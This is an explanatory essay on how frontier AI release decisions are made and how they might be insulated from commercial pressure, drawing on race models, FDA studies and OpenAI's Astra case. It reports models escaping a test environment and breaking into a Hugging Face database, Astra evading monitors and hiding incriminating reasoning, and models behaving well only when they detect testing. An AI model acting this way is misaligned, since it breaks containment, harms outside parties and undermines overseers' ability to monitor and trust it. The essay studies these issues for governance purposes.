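# Shielding decisions to release high-risk AI from commercial pressure

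## What a release decision is and who takes it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train these models at great expense and sell access to them. Before they do, someone has to make a release decision, which is a judgement that the model is safe enough to make available to anyone beyond the people developing it, including other staff at the company.

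The company developing a model still mostly decides for itself whether to release it, but legislators have begun to shape how it decides. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act both call for developers to explain in writing how they assess and limit the most serious risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* responds to both.

### Forms of release

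A company can let a model out by degrees, and the degrees differ mainly in how much it can take back afterwards.

Internal deployment is the use of a model for practical work inside the company that built it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the most advanced systems to be deployed internally first, because a company that automates its own research pulls further ahead of its rivals. Some systems may never be released outside the company. Internal deployment is in principle easy to reverse, since the company holds every copy and can switch the model off at will, but doing so does not undo what the model has already done. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models unavailable to the public had escaped a test environment and broken into a database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people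 worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. That is a good reason to treat internal deployment as a release in its own right. Under the scheme in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model moves from research in sealed-off environments to internal deployment and then to external deployment, and needs a safety review before each step.

A company can go a little further and give access to selected partners, such as outside testers, security firms or a few trusted customers. It knows who they are, can limit what they do and can close their accounts. It cannot take back what they have already learned or made, for instance a working attack on a piece of software.

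When a company gives the public access through its servers, the model stays on those servers and users send it requests through a chatbot or an API (the interface that other software uses to call the model). The company can still watch for misuse, make the model refuse more requests, or withdraw it. Withdrawal remains technically easy, but it becomes commercially harder as more customers build products on the model.

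Offering a model's weights for download is the one form of release that a company cannot undo. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model, alter it, train it to stop refusing requests, and pass it on. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for judging its models, accordingly lists the release of weights among the changes that can make an earlier safety review out of date.

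A developer can release one model in several forms at once, so a release decision is often more a choice of who gets which functions, and when, than a yes or a no. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the general public got access through the company's servers, while only selected users got the strongest cybersecurity functions at first, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) had reported two days earlier.

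### From test to decision: GPT-6 Astra

Astra also illustrates the usual steps in a release decision. The rules for it came from the *Preparedness Framework*, a safety framework. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a test shows that a model has crossed a threshold. A threshold is a level of capability, fixed in advance, beyond which the company must have stronger safeguards.

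OpenAI applies its thresholds to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. A model at the "High" level makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level creates an unprecedented kind of threat, and needs adequate safeguards even during development. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

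Before a release decision, every model that the policy covers goes through automated tests, and human experts do slower testing where the reviewers want more evidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Some of those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI also tested it on 20 more recent ones. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had it attack a hardened web browser, and it built an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

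The results go into written reports. One covers what the model can do, and another covers how it could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each harm, and the remaining risk. This comes close to a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Unlike a table of scores, a safety case includes the reasoning from the scores to a conclusion, so critics can challenge that reasoning. OpenAI introduced safety cases in 2026. Its governance framework also requires it to document why it finds the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. The public gets a system card, which is a long account of the tests and safeguards. OpenAI published one for Astra as well.

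An internal advisory group of company leaders reads the reports and recommends release, more testing or better safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then decides. The chief executive answers to the board, which at OpenAI works through a Safety and Security Committee and can reverse the decision. At Anthropic, a Long-Term Benefit Trust with no financial stake elects most of the directors. Other developers follow a similar pattern, and OpenAI notes that its two reports parallel Anthropic's practice.

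In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra and would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. This was a hold, a decision to delay or refuse a release until the model meets stated conditions. OpenAI said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model's cyber capabilities before deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused some training for two weeks and trained Astra to refuse more requests. In tests that tried to trick the models into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. US officials also got a preview under a voluntary scheme that can give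 them access to a model for up to 30 days, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*.

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were now sufficient. It released the model on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning.

A reviewer's objection does not have to lead to a hold. Someone with higher authority may decide to release anyway, which is called an override. OpenAI's rules allow overrides by letting its leadership reject the advisory group's recommendations.

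### The company as judge of its own product

At nearly every step in this chain, the company judging the model also sells it. OpenAI wrote the threshold, paid for its own tests of Astra, read the results, judged its own safeguards sufficient, and now earns the revenue. This is a conflict of interest even if everyone involved is honest. Commercial pressure is any influence on the decision that comes from revenue, investors, rivals, customers or staff shareholdings rather than from evidence about risk.

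The conflict matters more because tests rarely give a plain answer. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, test scores inform a "holistic judgment" about whether a model has crossed a threshold. The last question is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and there is no number that defines what is sufficient. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, reported that the model was better aligned than its predecessor and much harder to trick. It also reported that Astra was harder to monitor. The model was less likely to write down incriminating reasoning, and it sometimes succeeded in evading the company's monitors when researchers told it to. OpenAI weighed all this and released the model, and it may well have been right. But an outsider who reads the findings and the decision can't tell how much the wish to launch influenced it.

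A developer can also change the standard a model must meet for release. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had earlier ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but that its revised policy of April 2025 allowed for the release of a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's standard now depends partly on what competitors do, although to loosen it in this way OpenAI must find that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival.

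Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that in August 2026, with Astra waiting, OpenAI announced another rewrite of its safety policy, saying the policy no longer fitted the systems it was building. The 2025 version required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards for that level. The rewrite could be innocent, since OpenAI had already expected in 2025 to update the policy before any model reached that level, and most of the rules date from 2023 and were bound to age. But a company that can revise the standard while a product waits on it will be tempted to weaken it, however carefully the policy is drafted.

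Some of the evidence points the other way. OpenAI held Astra back and accepted new monitoring that adds roughly 20% to the computing load. Later in September it decided against releasing the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar", as CBS News put it in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI's safety standard can therefore stop a release, at least for a time, but it is harder to know from outside how high that standard is and whether it would stop a product the company needed more badly. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026 to serve on its safety committee, asks for stricter proof. He writes in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the world should judge all AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

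### GPT-2, an early case

OpenAI faced a smaller version of the problem in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and other deceptive writing. AI researchers usually put finished models online for anyone to download, but OpenAI published a small version in February and larger ones over the following months, watching for misuse, before publishing the full model in November.

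*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral study, draws on 42 interviews with people in AI research and examines this "staged release" and its weaknesses. OpenAI identified the danger, set the timetable and decided when to release the next larger version. No outside body had a formal say. Staged release also works only if other groups with the same skills hold back. An undergraduate reproduced GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding the larger versions, and a fuller replication followed. For the successor, GPT-3, OpenAI kept the weights private and offered access through an API, which gave it far more control over use and a product to sell.

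In 2019, the feared harm from GPT-2 was a flood of convincing fake text, and the model was a research project that earned OpenAI attention but hardly any money. Astra is a commercial product that can find unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The same company still decides whether to release its models, though the danger and the revenue have both grown.

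### Insulation, politics and accountability

Insulation means rules that keep commercial interests from changing a release decision. These rules cover who decides, what information they have and what incentives they face. In everyday use, the word often means independence of any kind, and this broader meaning causes problems.

Moving a release decision from a company to a ministry removes an improper commercial interest but may introduce an improper political one. An official whose salary doesn't depend on sales may still answer to a minister who wants the country's leading AI company to win, or who wants to punish a company that has fallen out with the government. The American preview scheme is hard to assess for political influence because the White House has not published the scheme's rules.

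Reviewers who are insulated from commercial pressure should still be accountable, which means they have to give reasons, submit to scrutiny and lose the job if they do it badly enough. A panel that nobody could question or dismiss would be safe from commercial pressure, but its mistakes would go uncorrected. Insulation and accountability conflict because they often depend on the same power. A board that can remove a reviewer for poor judgement can also remove one for blocking a lucrative launch. Whoever designs the review process therefore has to decide the grounds for removal and who checks them.

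OpenAI commits to recording its advisory group's reasoning, giving employees a summary on request, and publishing its reasons for major releases. These accountability rules make it easier to criticise a bad decision afterwards, but they don't change the incentives of the people who make it.

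## Deciding whether a release decision needs insulation

Insulating a release decision makes sense only if commercial pressure changes what companies decide and removing that pressure does more good than harm. The evidence that pressure distorts safety decisions is patchy for AI and much better for medicines, where researchers can study decades of approvals.

### Channels of commercial pressure

OpenAI was under pressure from a rival's release and a launch date when it released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. Google had released Gemini 3 in mid-November. Two weeks later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff and postponed other projects in order to improve ChatGPT, Fortune reported. OpenAI had taken three months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 but planned to release GPT-5.2 in under a month, according to 9to5Mac. Some employees reportedly asked for a later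 date so that they could improve the model (*OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after 'code red' memo*).

The case is weaker than it first looks because nobody reported that the employees were worried about safety. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) also reports that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, denied that the launch was a direct result of the code red. Gemini 3 hurt ChatGPT less than Altman had feared, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*, though a company can still rush to meet a threat it has overestimated.

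Competition can also lead a company to change its own rules. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that one-sided promises no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to TechTrenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. The State of AI reports that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, told the Wall Street Journal that safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving.

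Investors matter more as companies prepare to sell shares to the public. In the prospectus for its planned listing, Anthropic told investors that new models drive its revenue and that staying at the frontier involves a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases, according to Wang and Soni (2026), *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. It had released a new model ten days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slower pace. It has also committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all on computing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. NDTV Profit noted that many of these costs are fixed while revenue rises and falls with use, so slow growth could leave Anthropic short of cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, infers from the filing that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless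 its models help to build their successors. That would create pressure to deploy models internally as well as to sell them.

Caution may itself lower a company's share price. Axios suggested that some investors could discount Anthropic's stock because it is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. All this shows that Anthropic is exposed to investors, but not that investors have changed a release decision. OpenAI even offers a counterexample, since Altman signalled that it would not go ahead with its own listing while safety risks were mounting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

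Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and neither has a long-term contract, the Los Angeles Times reported. There is no sign that either has asked for an earlier launch. The documented pressure came from another large customer, the US government. The Trump administration wanted Anthropic to remove some of its safeguards, and when Anthropic refused, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. The president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the company warned investors that it might lose material revenue, as Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported.

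Staff shareholdings are the channel of commercial pressure with the least evidence. The planned listings could make many employees very rich, including some who run the tests and write the safety cases. There seems to be no publicly documented case of shareholdings changing a release decision. Such a case would be hard to spot, because an employee who owns shares and judges a model safe may be right.

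Long before a release decision, commercial pressure also affects how much evidence will be available to the people making it. Anthropic told investors that it must divide limited funds between computing power, staff and safety. In one sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety, according to Wang and Soni. Anthropic also acknowledged that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, CBS News reported. A reviewer with complete freedom to decide would still have to rely on the evidence the company had paid for.

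### The race model

None of these cases shows how much safety a company gives up to stay ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) approaches the question with a small mathematical model that many later papers build on.

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

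A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum *μ* measures how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. If *μ* is 2, the gap between the best and worst possible teams is twice what a team can gain by dropping every precaution.

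Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing only its own. Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team trims its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. The price is a greater risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which comes to *ε*/*n*. Gain and price balance at

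*s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

Safety falls as the number of teams grows. A team with many rivals will probably lose to one of them if it stays careful, so it gives up less by taking risks.

More information makes things worse. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones gamble to make up for their weakness, and a team of capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, but its safety depends on its lead. With a lead of *Δ* over the runner-up it chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, or total safety if the lead is bigger than *e*. A close race therefore produces a reckless winner. With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

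| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams can reduce the risk when skill counts for a lot and teams know only their own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. With *μ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%. Lower enmity reduces the risk in every case. Halving it to 0.5 lowers the 42% in the table to 23%.

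Racing also leaves the teams worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to calculate that the two fully informed teams in the table can each expect to gain 0.29, against 0.50 if both took every precaution. Executives can therefore sincerely want everyone to slow down and still not slow down alone. A windfall clause, which is a promise to share extraordinary profits, should have the same effect in the model as lower enmity, because a losing team that gets a share of the prize minds losing less.

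The finding about information complicates the case for openness at AI companies, since rivals can use benchmark scores and system cards to judge how close the race is. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing already encourages secrecy and so stifles public debate about the risks. The model is a reason to be selective about which capability results to publish and when, but not a reason to hide safety findings.

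The original 2013 model has one race, one winner and one possible disaster, and ordinary AI releases don't look much like that. Two later models add selfish reasons for a team to be careful. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the race has many rounds. Teams that ignore safety save money and move faster, but each violation adds to the chance of a setback that hits only them. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams split the market according to their speed, but a team earns nothing if outsiders find out that it has cut corners.

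Other researchers have tested the idea on people. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind led participants to make unsafe development choices, which fits the 2013 prediction that weak teams gamble.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents the newest of these models, with three companies and an 18-month sprint that ends in catastrophe 75% of the time, or 25% in a milder version. These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. In every case the paper reports, removing the contest to be first closes most of the gap between companies that race and companies that coordinate. Insulating the reviewers inside one company does not change the contest between companies.

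### Drug reviews against a deadline

The best measurements of how time pressure affects safety decisions come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve new drugs before anyone can sell them. Until 1992, the FDA could take as long as it liked to review a drug. Congress then let it collect fees from drug companies in return for faster reviews. The FDA had six months to review a priority drug and 12 months to review a standard one, reduced to ten after 1997. It had to meet the deadline for 90% of drugs or risk losing tens of millions of dollars. By 2008, the fees paid for about half of its $680 million budget for new drug reviews.

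In a study published in March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, compared drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. He found that 14% of the near-deadline drugs later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of the others. He counted a problem as serious if the drug was withdrawn or received a new "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the FDA said its own approval dates differed from his, and Janet Woodcock, its head of drug evaluation, said the agency "won't approve a drug if we're not ready".

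Carpenter then admitted that he had left out four or five black box warnings, said that the FDA had missed many too, and published his raw data. The corrected rates were 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The threefold difference is still large, but it is based on about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, which is few enough that four or five missing warnings matter.

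In a larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues used data on 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 to estimate how likely the FDA was to approve a pending drug in each month of its review. Once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, approval was eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and its likelihood had fallen nearly twelvefold by the eighth. There was no such peak in earlier decades. When the deadline for standard drugs moved from 12 months to ten, the peak moved with it, which is hard to explain by anything about the drugs themselves.

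They then followed 337 drugs after approval, allowing for the year, the disease, the drug's novelty and the maker's experience. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.92 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons, compared with other drugs. Safety alerts were also more common. Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggested this was because deadlines left less time for the last stage of deliberation, when reviewers settle warnings and plans for managing risk.

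The FDA's side did not accept this either. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, one of whom was the FDA economist who had answered Carpenter in 2008, argued that the study contained errors and left out obvious confounding variables. The difficulty of a case, for example, could both lengthen a review and make later trouble more likely. After correcting the data and adding variables, they found the link "neither robust nor statistically significant".

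Evidence from a different kind of deadline helps answer that objection. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges caused more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. A holiday doesn't make a drug harder to assess, so haste seems a likelier explanation than hard cases. Reviewers fairly clearly bunch their approvals before deadlines, and they probably make worse decisions when they do, though how much worse is disputed.

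These results also suggest that insulating reviewers from sales may not be enough. The surges in approvals that Cohen and colleagues found occurred without quotas or explicit incentives, because people wanted to clear their desks. An AI reviewer with no shares and no sales target could still rush if the company has already announced a launch, or if a government has only 30 days to look at a model. In a summary published by the Cato Institute, Cohen and colleagues propose spreading approvals more evenly, or putting some of those made in busy periods in a "holding tank" for a second review. Either would be easy to adopt for AI models.

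### The case against insulation

How much risk to accept, and for what benefit, is a question of values as well as evidence. A panel of specialists has no more right than anyone else to answer it for everyone, and voters can't remove the panel if they dislike the answer. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, want independent bodies to set the thresholds for AI, as such bodies do for food and medicines. They partly accept this objection, since they would involve government, universities and civil society. But company executives are also unelected, and they have money at stake. The objection therefore applies mainly to letting experts choose their own standard, and much less to taking the decision away from the company.

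Delay also hurts people. Patients can die waiting for a drug that works. Tabarrok's *An FDA Report Card* examined nearly 200 products reviewed by 12 FDA divisions and found wide variation in performance. If the slower divisions catch no more dangers than the faster ones, their patients gain nothing from the longer wait. Similarly, a model that finds software flaws can help defenders repair them. While a reviewer holds the model back, those flaws stay open to attackers who have other tools.

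Insulated reviewers may also lean towards refusal. A reviewer who approves a harmful model will face an inquiry, while the people who would have benefited from a model that was never released don't know what they missed. From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics of the FDA objected to its slowness in approving drugs rather than its rejections. Carpenter and colleagues describe how deadlines reversed the incentive, because a missed deadline was visible at once, whereas the harm from a bad approval took years to appear. Which way reviewers lean seems to depend on which mistakes their overseers can see. Removing commercial pressure takes away one reason to approve a model, but it leaves the fear of blame in place unless someone also tracks the harm from holding models back needlessly.

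Some opponents of insulation would rely on the market. Anthropic told investors that it expects the market to reward safe and reliable systems, and the 2020 race model shows when that could work. If one of two equal companies doubles its speed by cutting corners, its market share rises from half to two-thirds. If it would lose everything when exposed, cutting corners is worthwhile only while the chance of exposure is below 25%, leaving aside the money it saves on precautions. Companies do face this discipline when customers suffer the harm and notice it. But a business that buys a coding assistant loses nothing when a stranger uses the same model to attack a hospital, so it has little reason to change supplier.

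Liability law is supposed to fill that gap by making companies pay for harm to people who aren't their customers. It may deter companies more than sceptics think, since media reports put Anthropic's likely value at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, and a company of that size could pay $100 billion in damages. Liability deters less when victims can't prove which model an attacker used, or when the harm exceeds what the company is worth. Anthropic has also warned that the damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. In that case, no insurer would have a reason to inspect the company's safeguards and charge more for bad ones.

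Perhaps the hardest objection is that rivals will release anyway. Kaplan raised it when explaining why Anthropic had dropped its commitment. A 2020 survey cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* counted 72 projects to build human-level AI in 37 countries, and the people behind several of them dismissed safety concerns. If one company holds back, a less careful one may release an equally dangerous system instead.

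The 2013 race model only partly supports this. In the table, the race between two fully informed teams ended in disaster 42% of the time. If one team commits to total safety whatever the other does, the chance of disaster falls to about 17%. The other team can then win without taking any risk when it is more capable, and takes just enough risk to make up the difference when it is less capable. But the careful team now wins one race in eight instead of half. One company's restraint can therefore make the world safer and still ruin the company, which any board would find hard to accept. With more rivals the benefit shrinks, because the careful company is less often one of the two leaders. Only [agreements between companies](#) or public rules would spread the disadvantage among competitors.

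These objections are strongest where a harm falls on customers, shows up quickly and can be undone. In those cases the market and the courts may well be enough, and a company can reasonably judge its own product. The objections are much weaker for publishing the weights of a dangerous model, or for releasing any model that could help someone kill thousands of strangers. An arrangement can insulate only decisions of that kind and leave routine releases alone.

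### The central-bank answer

One reply to the complaint about unelected experts is that elected politicians can still choose the goal. The British government gives the Bank of England an inflation target, currently 2%, and a committee at the Bank sets interest rates to meet it. Politicians can't overrule the committee from month to month, but if inflation misses the target by more than a percentage point, the Bank's governor has to explain why in a public letter.

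Governments let independent central banks set interest rates because they know they would be tempted to cut rates before an election. Since everyone expects a government to give in, few people believe its promise to keep inflation low. AI companies have a similar problem. A company may sincerely promise to hold back dangerous models, then convince itself that a finished model isn't so dangerous when a rival is a week ahead. It helps to hand the decision in advance to someone who won't face that temptation.

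The comparison with a central bank has three weaknesses. Statisticians publish the inflation rate every month, so anyone can check whether the Bank has hit its target, but nobody can observe the probability that a model will contribute to a catastrophe. A goal such as "sufficiently minimise the risk" is so vague that the experts who apply it also end up setting it. A central bank can also correct a mistake at its next meeting, but a company can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. And a central bank controls its own currency, whereas a reviewer in one AI company has no power over other companies.

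A government can set the goal and leave the assessment to others if the goal is precise enough. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has described a regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government sets a cap on it. The government would make the value judgement in public, and the assessors would answer a factual, though very uncertain, question. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* uses a scenario in which such a regime lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%, but this reduction is an assumption of the model, so it isn't evidence that the regime would work. At present, most companies set their own risk thresholds and can loosen them when they become hard to meet.

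### A break-even calculation

A rough sum shows how much a hold has to achieve before it is worth its cost. Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Suppose that a new model would add 10% to that, or $1.7 billion a quarter, and that a reviewer holds it back for six of the quarter's 13 weeks. The company loses 6/13 of $1.7 billion, or about $0.8 billion. Now suppose that the model could cause $100 billion of harm. The hold pays for itself if it lowers the probability of that harm by more than

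$0.8 billion ÷ $100 billion = 0.8 percentage points.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions, as the same sum shows for other sizes of harm and for a model that adds 30% to revenue:

| Possible harm | Break-even if the model adds 10% | Break-even if the model adds 30% |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 7.8 points | 23.5 points |
| $100 billion | 0.8 points | 2.4 points |
| $1 trillion | 0.08 points | 0.24 points |

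Lost revenue is only a rough guide to what a hold costs. The lost profit may be smaller, because running the new model would also have cost money, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in that quarter. The loss could also be bigger, because customers without long contracts may leave for a rival and stay there. A fall in the share price could be much larger than either effect. If the company is worth $2 trillion and a hold lowers its share price by 1%, the owners lose $20 billion, 25 times the lost revenue. The executives who make the decision will certainly feel that loss, but the public shouldn't count all of it as a cost, because rivals' shareholders would gain some of the money.

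The calculation also leaves out the loss to users, many of whom would have got more value from the model than they paid for it, and it leaves out holds that achieve nothing. A hold lowers the risk only if someone uses the six weeks to run better tests, improve the safeguards or warn the people who might be attacked. If three in four holds turn out to be needless, the useful one has to justify the cost of all four, and the break-even rises to about 3.1 percentage points. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime, even a well-used hold may prevent very little.

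However, the calculation expresses every harm in money, which works badly for deaths and not at all for human extinction. The probabilities are just as unreliable. No existing test can show a reviewer whether six more weeks of work will lower a risk by 0.8 points or by 0.2, and the people best placed to guess usually work for the company.

The sum also leaves out who bears the harm, which matters most for the choice about insulation. A company that expects to pay for only a tenth of a $100 billion disaster has $10 billion at stake, so a hold makes financial sense for it only if it lowers the risk by about 8 percentage points. For society as a whole, 0.8 points is enough. A company under commercial pressure will be inclined to refuse any hold that falls between those two figures, because the hold benefits society but loses the company money.

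## Separating the builders from the judges inside a company

When holding back a release would be good for the public but bad for the company, it will happen only if someone inside the company can safely ask for it. Directors can help, but they work part-time and mostly see what executives send them. Employees do most of the risk assessment, so its independence depends on who does it, whom they report to, who sets their pay and budget, who can dismiss them, and who makes the final decision when they object.

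### Reporting lines, pay and dismissal

The people who build a model know it best and can test it most easily, but they have spent months trying to make it succeed. A separate testing team is less invested in the model's success, but it knows less about the model and depends on the builders for access and time. Companies can split the work, so that builders run quick tests during training and a separate team does a fuller assessment before release. This works only if the builders hand over the model early enough for a bad result to affect the release decision.

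If the head of the team that judges a model's risks reports to the executive in charge of research or products, every objection goes first to someone with a launch date to meet. That executive can delay an objection by asking for one more test, or decide that it is too minor for the chief executive, without openly suppressing it. Reporting directly to the chief executive avoids this, and a second reporting line to the board means that the chief executive can't hold back objections either.

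Pay is harder to fix. If the head of testing owns $5 million of company shares, a hold that lowers the share price by 1% costs that person $50,000, and a launch that raises it by 10% brings in $500,000. This can affect the decision even if nobody mentions it. In 2009, after the banking crisis, the Financial Stability Forum, a group of national financial authorities, called on banks to pay their risk staff independently of the business areas those staff oversee. An AI company can't simply copy this rule, because a bank has many business areas and a frontier developer has little business apart from its models. It could instead pay reviewers mostly in cash, or in shares they can't sell for several years, so that they would also lose money if a disaster followed the launch.

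Besides a secure salary, AI reviewers need the resources to do their work, above all computing power, because a thorough search for dangerous abilities can require running the model a great many times. If the research division controls the computers, it also controls how thoroughly reviewers can test the model.

Under European Union banking law, a bank can't remove its head of risk unless the directors who supervise management approve first. There seems to be no comparable rule for AI companies.

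The company must also decide what happens when a reviewer objects to a launch. If the reviewer can only advise, the chief executive can go ahead anyway. A stronger rule requires the chief executive to give written reasons or sends the dispute to the board. A still stronger rule requires the reviewer's signature as well as the chief executive's before any launch. Giving reviewers more power makes it harder to launch a dangerous model, but it also makes it easier for one mistaken reviewer to block a safe one.

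### Three lines and internal audit

Many listed companies, especially banks, arrange these roles according to the Institute of Internal Auditors' three-lines model. The first line is the teams that make and sell the product, which are responsible for its risks. The second line is a risk function that advises and monitors those teams and challenges their judgements. The third line is internal audit, which takes no part in daily operations. It checks whether everyone else manages risk properly and reports to the board instead of to management.

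At an AI company, the research and product teams would train the model and be responsible for its risks. A chief risk officer's staff would set the standard for tests and report how dangerous the model is, and the head of internal audit would tell the board how far to trust that report. If the risk officer reports that a model is below the threshold for help with biological weapons, an auditor might find, without repeating the tests, that the testers used an early version of the model or stopped at the first reassuring result.

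Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that companies like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic should employ internal auditors, which none of them seemed to do when he wrote. Much of his argument concerns weaknesses in how companies test their models. A company may never test for some dangerous ability, and laboratory results may be a poor guide to what a model does in the world. Developers who run their own tests may unconsciously play down a worrying result. A model might also behave well only because it has detected that it is being tested. Auditors could ask how the company chose its tests, sit in on discussions of the results and question how people interpret them.

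The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 exposed such a gap. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. An auditor might not have foreseen the escape either, but could have asked who decided to leave the model unmonitored, and on what evidence.

Auditors could also check whether a company follows its own safety framework. Schuett fears that staff who face a costly pause will comply only superficially. Auditors might notice this by interviewing staff and reading the documents. The board would then have a source of information besides the executives, and worried employees could approach someone outside their management chain.

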